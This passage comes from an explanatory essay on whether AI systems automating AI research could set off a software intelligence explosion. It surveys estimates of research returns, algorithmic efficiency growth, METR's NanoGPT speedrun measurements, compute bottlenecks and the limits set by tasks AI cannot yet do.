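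Institutions could be at fault in other ways. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may do more research to defend their market position, and that governments may spend too little on basic science. These explanations could account for much of the decline in the figures for companies and the whole economy. They are less convincing for chips and crops, where output is measured in physical quantities, such as bushels per acre, regardless of whether anyone profits.

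In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, the agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) object to comparing research with growth in the same period. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises yields over many years and loses value over time. Some research may only maintain past gains, for example when breeders replace a variety that pests have evolved to overcome. That work counts as effort but adds nothing to measured growth. The delay between research and higher yields matters less for the ratios in the table if effort has grown steadily, because effort 20 years ago was growing at the same rate as effort today.

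Researchers also disagree about what it means for ideas to get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues say that ideas are getting harder to find if the same number of researchers can't maintain the same percentage growth. They concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. An essay from the OECD describes a less demanding standard, which is met if the same number of researchers keeps adding the same absolute amount. Between 1980 and 2008, US corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 to 150. The growth rate therefore fell from 1.5 to 1 per cent a year, which means that research became less productive by Bloom and colleagues' standard but not by the other.

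For AI, this disagreement is mostly about terminology, since constant absolute gains correspond to a β of one. How research effort is measured matters much more. The OECD essay treats US agricultural research as roughly constant over those 28 years, which implies a β of about one for corn. Bloom and colleagues count research aimed specifically at corn yields, which grew several times over between 1969 and 2009, and estimate that β is 4.5 or more.

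Growth can also speed up while research productivity falls, if research effort rises quickly enough. The essay *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* accepts that ideas get harder to find but points out that growth has sped up over the long run of history, which suggests that people's ability to find ideas usually improved faster. On this view, the slowdown of the past 50 years is an exception.

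### Which causes would affect AI researchers

AI systems doing research would run out of easy ideas, much as people do. A more capable model might find solutions that people miss, but it would also find the easiest of those first.

The burden of knowledge should be lighter for AI systems than for people. Each human researcher may need 20 years of education, whereas a company can train a model once and run many copies of it. One model can also know several fields well enough to do work that would otherwise take a team of specialists. Some of the burden would remain, since developers have to teach new discoveries to each generation of models, and much research skill is not written down for models to learn. The benefit may also be smaller in AI research than in older sciences, because newcomers to a young field may need only a few years to reach the frontier.

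The average ability of a growing AI workforce would not fall either, because the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. But identical copies may be more likely than people to have the same ideas. If so, duplicated work would offset some of this advantage.

Obstacles to selling inventions would matter little inside an AI company, which can use a better training method in its own research without finding a buyer. They would matter more if the company had to fund further research from sales. The delays that Alston and Pardey describe should also be shorter for software than for seeds, which farmers have to test and grow.

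If historical β partly reflects human limits, it is too high for AI researchers, and r is too low. After correcting for falling ability, the ratio for the US economy is about 0.65, so removing the other human limits would have to raise it by another 50% or so to reach one. The burden of knowledge might account for that much or far less, because the trends in inventors' ages and team sizes show the direction of its effect but not how much of the decline it caused. The ratio for chips is above one even with human researchers, so the uncertainty there is how much of the progress came from outside the industry's own research.

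## How much AI software has improved for the research put in

Most central estimates of r for AI software lie between 0.8 and 1.9, so they don't show clearly whether r is above or below the threshold of one. Researchers estimate r the same way they do for chips and crops, but AI companies publish little about how much research they do or how much it improves their software.

### Estimating r from two growth rates

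Researchers again calculate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume, in round numbers, that efficiency, research staff and experimental compute all triple every year, which makes r one. They measure growth in doublings because percentages would distort the result. Tripling is about 1.58 doublings, so if efficiency tripled each year while research effort only doubled, r would be about 1.58. Dividing the percentage increases, 200 by 100, would give 2.

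Because staff and compute usually grow at different rates, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of research spending. If a company spends a third of its research budget on staff and two-thirds on compute, and staff double every year while compute quadruples, then research effort grows by (1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 2) = 1.67 doublings a year. This method assumes that the company divides its budget well, so that an extra dollar adds as much to research whether it is spent on people or chips. Another approach is to subtract the growth of prices from the growth of total research spending, but no existing price index suits AI research, where computing gets cheaper quickly and wages don't.

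The ratio equals r only if both growth rates have been steady. Suppose r is one, and efficiency and effort both double every year. If effort then starts to triple every year, efficiency at first keeps growing at close to its old rate, and the ratio drops to about 0.63 even though returns have not changed. Cunningham and colleagues think past progress was smooth enough for the method, but they don't expect it to stay smooth if AI starts to speed up research. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

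### The published estimates

The lowest central estimate, an r of 0.83, comes from computer chess. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used data on Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers publish their tests of its playing strength and how much strength it gains from running faster. An improvement in play can therefore be expressed as an equivalent gain in speed.

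In their paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared efficiency gains in several areas of AI with growth in the number of researchers. The compute needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. It halved every four to six months for translation and every four months for Go. For language models, Eth and Davidson chose a halving time of six months, which falls between an estimate of eight months for training and an estimate of less than four months for the cost of running a model. They estimated that r is between 1 and 4.

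Progress in these fields has been fast. Eth and Davidson also cite a survey of algorithms of all kinds, which found that nearly half of the types it covered had barely improved in several decades, at least for problems with very large datasets. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had improved faster than that.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They started from data on computer vision and adjusted for two ways a software intelligence explosion would differ from past research. Experimental compute would stop growing, which lowers r, and AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous, which raises it. Within their range, they give equal probability to equal proportional steps, so the probability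 that r is above one is a little under 60 per cent.

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reported an r of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Karthik Tadepalli collects these figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and adds his own, focusing mainly on the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it. Averaging four measures, he estimates that efficiency grows 2.51-fold a year. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown 2.36-fold a year since late 2022, which gives an r of 1.07. That figure covers only the efficiency half of his model, which has a separate condition for how much of the research AI can do.

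| Estimate | Field | Method | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | Gains in one program's playing strength, from its test records | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | Efficiency gains compared with number of researchers | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | Past growth rates, adjusted for fixed compute and smarter AI | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
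| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Efficiency gains compared with research inputs | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Efficiency gains compared with research inputs | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | Average of four efficiency measures compared with company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | Round growth rates for efficiency, staff and compute | 1 | none given |

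The ranges were produced in different ways. Tadepalli calculated his range for chess from the estimate's standard error, while Davidson and Houlden set theirs partly by judgement. The estimates also share much of their data. Both Forethought papers draw heavily on the same 2024 study, and Tadepalli takes one of his staff figures from Ho and Whitfill. The rough agreement among the seven estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

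### How fast efficiency has grown

Efficiency growth is hard to observe directly, so researchers usually calculate how much capabilities rose and subtract the part that extra training compute explains, much as economists estimate total factor productivity. Errors in the compute figures therefore cause errors in the efficiency estimates, and outsiders know those figures only roughly for models released since 2024.

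The most widely used estimate comes from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and others examined 231 language models. They found that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell to roughly a third each year. The study covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Two later estimates include the stages that follow. One is that the compute needed falls 3.5-fold a year, and the other, by Ho himself, is that it falls tenfold. Ho gives the tenfold figure in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which argues that few people understand how much software progress matters.

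A 2026 forum essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three figures that agree more closely. They imply that the compute or money needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, and include a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that efficiency improves fourfold a year. But they don't all measure the same thing, since one concerns the compute used in training and another comes from the prices companies charge to run openly available models.

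Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly developers catch up with an earlier frontier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a line through the models released between 2023 and 2025 that had reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. It found that the compute needed for a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency by the usual definition, but a developer that is catching up can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which a company at the frontier cannot do. The rate may therefore be far too high for a company whose AI has to make its own discoveries.

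Other work suggests that the usual estimate is too high. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They tested on small models how much compute the period's main innovations saved. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others taken from other papers for less than another tenfold, for a total of under 100-fold. Much of the remainder came from methods that help only when models are large.

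The table shows what r would be at each of these rates if research effort had tripled every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining (Ho and others, 2024) | 3-fold | 1 |
| All training stages, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
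| All training stages, higher estimate (Epoch AI) | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| Catching up with earlier models (MIRI) | 16- to 60-fold | 2.5 to 3.7 |

The estimates that Tadepalli averages also vary widely. His r would be 1.36 if he used only the price of running models, 1.15 if he used only pretraining, and 0.1 if he counted only the gains that work at every scale. He gives the price measure half the weight because it comes closest to what his model needs, although it relies on a small set of AI models over less than two years. He first had to remove the effect of cheaper hardware from this measure. Uncorrected prices for a given capability have fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

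### What counts as research effort

Staff numbers are a crude measure of research because they include people who do none and count a new graduate the same as a leading scientist. The leading companies have more than doubled their staff every year, but Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector has grown by only about 23 per cent a year. Dividing by the sector-wide rate instead would raise his r from 1.07 to about 4.4. The sector-wide rate makes more sense if companies learn a lot from each other's work, and the company rate if they keep most discoveries secret. The staff figures also cover a different period from most of the efficiency measures: they begin in late 2022, while three of the four efficiency measures go back to 2012.

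Experimental compute grew alongside staff, and probably faster. An estimate that divides by staff alone therefore credits researchers with progress that extra chips made possible. Ho and Whitfill suggest weighting compute at about two-thirds. With that weight, research effort grows about 3.2-fold a year, and Tadepalli's r falls from 1.07 to 0.8.

The relevant r may be lower still for self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips. If people account for a third of research effort and AI multiplies only their part, a one per cent rise in research labour adds a third of a per cent to effort. An r of 0.8 then becomes about 0.27, unless better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between researchers and compute. Davidson and Houlden make the same assumption when they adjust for fixed compute, but their median is still 1.2, partly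 because they also allow for AI researchers becoming smarter.

Data may be another missing input. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of internet text and the exercises that companies buy or build for the later stages of training. If he is right, some of the measured efficiency growth came from spending on data. None of the staff counts include this spending, and hardly any estimates of it exist. Some of these gains are also hard to repeat. For example, developers can remove duplicate text from a dataset only once. But Cunningham and colleagues think that companies can keep producing more material for the later stages of training, and that AI could help.

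### A public contest to train a small model faster

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers race to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in predicting text. Everyone uses the same eight chips, but contestants may change almost anything else about the training. They publish the code for every record, so outsiders can see both the improvements and some of the work behind them, which is rare.

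METR (2026) used the contest to estimate how much work each improvement took. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up. METR interviewed two contributors who held 25 of the records between them, and asked about six of these in detail. The contributors had spent between 5 and 40 hours on each of the six, about 140 hours in total, for a combined improvement of 9.8 per cent. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

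For the other records, METR had an AI model read the code and discussions and estimate the hours involved. The model's total for the six records from the interviews was 37 per cent too low, so METR scaled up all the model's estimates to match. The result was about 1,650 hours of work over the whole contest, worth $250,000 at $150 an hour. This is probably still too low, because METR left out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors had spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas, as well as the work behind any research papers that contestants used.

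The first 18 records made training about 14 times as fast in eight months, because contestants mostly brought in techniques that already existed. Each one per cent improvement cost about $200 of work. From January 2025, contestants increasingly had to invent their own methods. Over the next fifteen months they made training 2.3 times as fast, and each further one per cent took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. Using existing techniques was therefore much cheaper than inventing new ones, which is consistent with the MIRI estimate.

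This cost did not rise as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Taken literally, that means a β of about zero, so ideas were not getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The two contributors said that the remaining ideas were getting harder to find, but that improvements in their own tools and intuition roughly made up for it. If so, the figures reflect both the depletion of ideas and the contestants' growing skill.

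METR's figures also show why a short record gives a poor estimate of r. With a β of zero, r would have no upper limit. But cumulative effort rose about fivefold (2.3 doublings) after the first 18 records, while training speed rose by only 1.2 doublings, which puts r at about 0.5. The two results differ because the second counts only effort within the contest, including the easy early gains. If each hour keeps adding the same percentage, each doubling of cumulative effort will bring more doublings of speed than the last, and the second estimate will rise as the contest goes on.

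### What AI models added

METR also gave the task to six AI models. Each worked on its own, starting from the 78th record, a version with a training time of about 86 seconds. People had already optimised this version heavily, and it included some changes found by AI. Each AI model could spend up to $10,000 over five days, and METR's software prompted it to continue if it tried to stop early. Running experiments usually took 70 to 90 per cent of the money.

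METR compares the models with people by what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is the better use of money. The apparent gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speed-up, about 1.5 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about one per cent. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have bought about four per cent.

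The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. He praised GPT-5.5 for a faster way of loading the training data, but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs". He would have rejected others as too fragile, such as stopping the training as soon as the model reached the target.

The horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work, which METR knows only roughly. If people could gain one per cent for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120. At $10,000, it would be $14,400. The size of the models' improvements is more certain, and it was small regardless of the cost of human work. Several newer models might do better. METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*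 points out.

A contest on such a small model can still produce ideas that are useful for large ones. In an earlier note on the speedrun, METR (2026) gives the example of the Muon optimizer, a method for adjusting a model's internal values during training. Muon set the third record, and developers later used it to train the large language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The contest also shows how much progress people can make without more hardware for each training run. The two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one of them said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute".

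That may not be true in a company that trains frontier models. A speedrun contestant can test an idea in two minutes, while a company may need millions of dollars of computing to learn whether a change works at full scale. A method that helps only large models would never set a record in the contest. Gundlach's team found that new algorithms save more compute as models grow, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a member of the team, then used the speedrun to measure algorithmic progress. The contest also has a single, precise goal, whereas much of AI research is deciding what to aim for or giving models abilities that no existing test measures.

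The models' results are hard to generalise for other reasons too. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on this contest, and such training could make the models look better than they would on a new problem. On the other hand, METR's software probably spent money on needless experiments, which could make the models look worse. METR also tested the models without human help, and a researcher working with one of them might achieve more than either would alone.

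## Whether AI research is held back by computing power

Researchers can rarely tell in advance whether a new AI training method will work, so they test it by training models, which takes computing power. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the chips it has, but it doesn't add any chips. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion therefore argue that an AI workforce would soon have far more ideas than it could test. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) calls this the best objection, although he doubts that it succeeds.

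Diminishing returns strengthen the objection. A large AI workforce could plan each experiment better and waste less computing power, but only up to a point. If ideas kept getting harder to find after that, each further improvement would take more experiments than the last. With a fixed number of chips, progress would slow.

### Replacing experiments with researchers

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experimental compute, usually written σ (sigma). It describes how easily a company can make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. If σ is below one, the scarcer input eventually holds back the whole, much as a haulage firm with ten lorries gains little from its hundredth driver. If σ is above one, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. Economists often use this formula:

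research effort = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

C is experimental compute and L is research labour, and both start at 1. With equal weights, which Davidson also assumes, a 1% increase in either input at first raises research effort by 0.5%.

Suppose that the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while experimental compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and research effort becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), or just under 2. No number of researchers could raise it above 2, because the compute term stays at 0.5. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and research effort becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × 31.6)², or about 266. The table gives the results for other values.

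| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the researchers | Effort with 1,000,000 times the researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

The ceilings also depend on the weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill suggest for AI companies, the ceiling for a σ of 0.7 drops from 5 to about 2.6.

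Sceptics usually take σ from other industries. Davidson quotes a post by Epoch AI that cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. He has been told that economic estimates correspond to values between about 0.45 and 0.87, which would cap software progress at 2 to 100 times today's pace. Even if progress reached the cap, it would then slow because ideas would keep getting harder to find.

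### Evidence from the spending of AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for AI research itself. They first worked out what each value would mean for a company whose AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above one, growth is explosive under the usual condition that λ is larger than β. If σ is exactly one, λ multiplied by labour's share of research effort must be larger than β. If σ is below one, growth can be explosive only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. With a negative β, a fixed staff of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

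To estimate σ, they looked at how companies responded to changing prices. If wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of computing, a company that wants to keep its costs down should buy σ per cent more computing per employee. When wages quadruple relative to the price of computing, computing per employee doubles if σ is 0.5 and rises 16-fold if σ is 2. The share of the company's spending that goes to computing falls in the first case and rises in the second.

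The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers come from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu took wages from financial statements where they could and otherwise estimated them from job advertisements and salary websites. They took the price of computing from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

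The first version of the model compares labour with total research compute. It gives a σ of 2.58, at which a thousandfold rise in researchers alone would raise research effort about 330-fold if labour and compute had equal weights. The second version allows that larger frontier models may need larger experiments. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is research compute divided by the compute used to train its frontier models. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more near-frontier experiments.

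The two versions lead to different conclusions about the same shift in spending from wages to computing. One uses the price of computing, which fell sharply relative to wages, so companies that spent a growing share of their money on computing seem to have been replacing labour with it. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose relative to wages because frontier models grew so quickly. Companies that spend a growing share of their money on something whose relative price is rising probably can't easily do without it.

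The disagreement persisted when Whitfill and Wu used only DeepMind, where the wage data are best, and when they left out 2024, when AI may already have been helping with research. It also persisted when they used local wage levels to separate the effect of prices from other influences on companies' choices. Another check matters more than they suggest, because calculating the price of computing differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. At that value, research effort would have a ceiling, though a high one of over 300 with equal weights.

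The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu assumed research compute was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so one of the two inputs in the second version never changes. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

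They don't choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed drastically. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and say it is still unclear whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow.

### How much computing goes to experiments

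Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only a small part of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, but this estimate covers just one company. In January 2026, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these figures with the estimated cost of training the models each company released.

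| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest also includes spending on producing synthetic training data and on training models that the companies never release, so only part of it goes to experiments. Chips also tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final training runs, for example while researchers fix a failed job, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the cost.

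These figures imply that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for research as for training, whereas Whitfill and Wu assume that companies use a third as much. The press report behind their assumption may have counted experiments as training. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias their estimates of σ, as long as it was wrong by the same factor for every company and year.

Heavy spending on experiments shows that companies value them at present prices. This spending helps determine the weight of compute in the formula, but a single year's spending gives little information about σ, because two companies could spend the same share on computing today and respond very differently to a thousandfold increase in researchers.

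### Algorithms that need large training runs

A shortage of computing power could also hold back progress by limiting the size of training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of compute used in training.

The larger one was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network for processing text, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Gundlach's team trained small versions of both, with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If these trends held up to the larger training runs of 2017, the LSTM would have needed about 77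 times as much.

The other change was in how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and others found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan's group tested, but they diverge as training runs get larger.

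Gundlach's team estimates that, at the scale of 2023 training runs, switching to Transformers trained by Kaplan's recipe reduced the compute needed 352-fold, and Chinchilla scaling reduced it another 3.7-fold. Improvements that work equally well at every scale added only 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88 per cent of its doublings. Later refinements to the Transformer made almost no difference to how its performance improved with scale.

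This means measured algorithmic efficiency can rise without any new ideas. If developers keep using the same modern Transformer design but train it with more compute each year, its efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but not at all compared with an older Transformer. If training compute stopped growing, this part of measured progress would stop too. New discoveries could also become rarer, because a method that helps only in large training runs may look useless or even harmful in small ones. Estimates of r based on past efficiency growth would then be too high for self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips.

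The 2023 figures are extrapolated from models far smaller than the ones companies were training by then, and they are sensitive to how LSTMs improve with scale. Researchers have spent years learning to train large Transformers but much less time on large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study also leaves out gains since 2023 from reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error.

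In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further has no effect until the company has more compute.

They also offer a different explanation of the evidence. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because companies kept giving them larger training runs. The researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that needed more compute than anyone had, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, they might look for ways to make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories do today. Economists call this directed technical change.

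The NanoGPT speedrun gives this explanation some support, since contestants kept inventing ways to train a small model faster on the same chips. However, many university researchers had only small computing budgets between 2012 and 2023, which gave them good reason to look for algorithms that worked at small scale, yet the gains Gundlach's team could account for at that scale were far below the 3,360-fold gain at large scale.

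### Replies to the objection

Forethought points out that with better algorithms, both experiments and final training runs need less computing power. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company can train twice as many test models of a given capability on the same chips. The number of experiments would then grow along with the number of AI researchers, even without more chips.

But researchers may need to test ideas on models close to the current frontier, and a company that becomes more efficient usually trains more capable models too. Suppose such a company has enough research compute for a hundred experiments, each using one per cent as much compute as its largest training run. After efficiency doubles, the same chips can still run only a hundred experiments of that relative size.

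Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are so important. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is weaker evidence about leading companies, which may have kept running as many large experiments by spending much more on research.

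Researchers might also learn enough from small experiments. If results from a model trained with a thousandth of the compute apply reliably at full scale, a company can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-scale test. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their model, but find that a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. Kaplan's recipe for dividing compute shows how such predictions can fail. Later studies traced its error partly to the small size of the models it was based on, and the error wasted a lot of compute only at scales his group had not tested.

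A larger or more able workforce could also get more from its experiments by discarding weak ideas before testing them, stopping failing runs early and improving the code that experiments use. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. That exceeds the ceiling of five for a σ of 0.7, although the sample is small and the question concerned better researchers rather than more of them. There must be a limit to how much anyone can learn from one experiment, but no one knows how close current research is to it.

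Estimates from manufacturing may also be a poor guide. According to Davidson, they often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands or more. The estimates also tend to be higher when measured over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whatever they have in abundance. A factory might take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. That could be too optimistic if they needed experiments to learn which ways of working were effective.

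A comment on Davidson's post points out that the formula treats both inputs alike, so a low σ also caps what extra compute can achieve with a fixed staff. Over 13 years, the compute available for experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while research labour grew by three or four. If σ were low, labour should have become a severe bottleneck, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on computing as it got cheaper. Neither seems to have happened. But this is evidence only against a low σ for total compute. The number of near-frontier experiments has changed much less, so σ could still be low for those.

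Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. Based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, he considers a ceiling below ten times the present pace implausible. Within his range, he expects compute to matter little until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The earlier table suggests it would matter sooner, since a thousandfold rise in researchers increases effort 32-fold if σ is 1 but only tenfold if σ is 0.83. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute for training could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

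### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers can now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of historical data. They propose randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much each researcher improves the software. Random assignment would ensure that the results don't simply reflect companies giving more chips to their best teams. They also propose testing whether algorithms developed in small training runs still work in large ones, which would show how far researchers can rely on small experiments.

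Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring σ directly by varying both the labour and the computing power that each team receives. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI labour instead. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The changes would probably have to be larger than that. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if σ is 2, a difference managers could hardly judge by guessing. A tenfold increase in researchers raises effort 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5 and 4.3-fold if σ is 2. AI labour would make such an increase affordable, although the result might not apply to human researchers or to more capable AI. Testing whether small-scale algorithms work at the frontier would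 be harder, because it takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

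## Research tasks that AI cannot yet do

A company could have plenty of computing power but still have AI models that can't do some of its research. Suppose a researcher spends 90 days of a 100-day project writing code and running tests, and the other ten deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding and testing instantaneous, the project still takes ten days, so research runs at most ten times as fast. If AI makes the coding and testing ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, so research runs about five times as fast. For a hundredfold speed-up, AI would have to do at least 99 per cent of the work, even if it did its share instantaneously.

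The tenfold limit assumes that people can switch to whatever work remains. In a team of ten where only one person can decide what to try, and already does so full-time, automating the other nine jobs might not speed up the project at all. But a company can exceed the limit if automated work can replace some of the remaining work, for example by testing a hundred ideas instead of spending a week choosing the best one. How far it can do this depends on the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which is different from the elasticity between researchers and experimental compute.

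Economists trace this weakest-link problem to William Baumol, who pointed out in the 1960s that a string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as when it was written. As other industries become more productive, work of this kind takes up a growing share of costs and holds back overall growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones built the idea into their 2017 model of automation, in which rapid progress on some tasks can't sustain growth if other essential tasks lag behind. They therefore emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies their model to AI research and finds a less demanding condition.

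### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli objects to the usual growth equation because it adds up all research effort regardless of who supplies it. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a strong one.

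His own model divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. If AI can already write code and a new model writes better code with the same computing power, efficiency has risen but capability has not. The number of human researchers and the inference compute that runs the AI researchers are both fixed, and the company divides them among the tasks to maximize research output.

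The amount of AI labour available is limited by how efficiently AI uses compute. Suppose that a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough inference compute to match the output of another 9,000. Its research effort can't exceed that of 10,000 people, even if AI can do nearly every task. When AI learns to do more tasks, the company has to spread the same compute over more of them. With a fixed amount of compute, the limit rises only if AI can do the same work using less of it.

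Capability sets a separate limit, which applies even if AI labour is unlimited. If AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks, research effort can rise to at most

(1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ))

times what the human researchers could achieve alone. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table shows how much the limit depends on it.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if σ = 0 | Limit if σ = 0.5 | Limit if σ = 0.61 |
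|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
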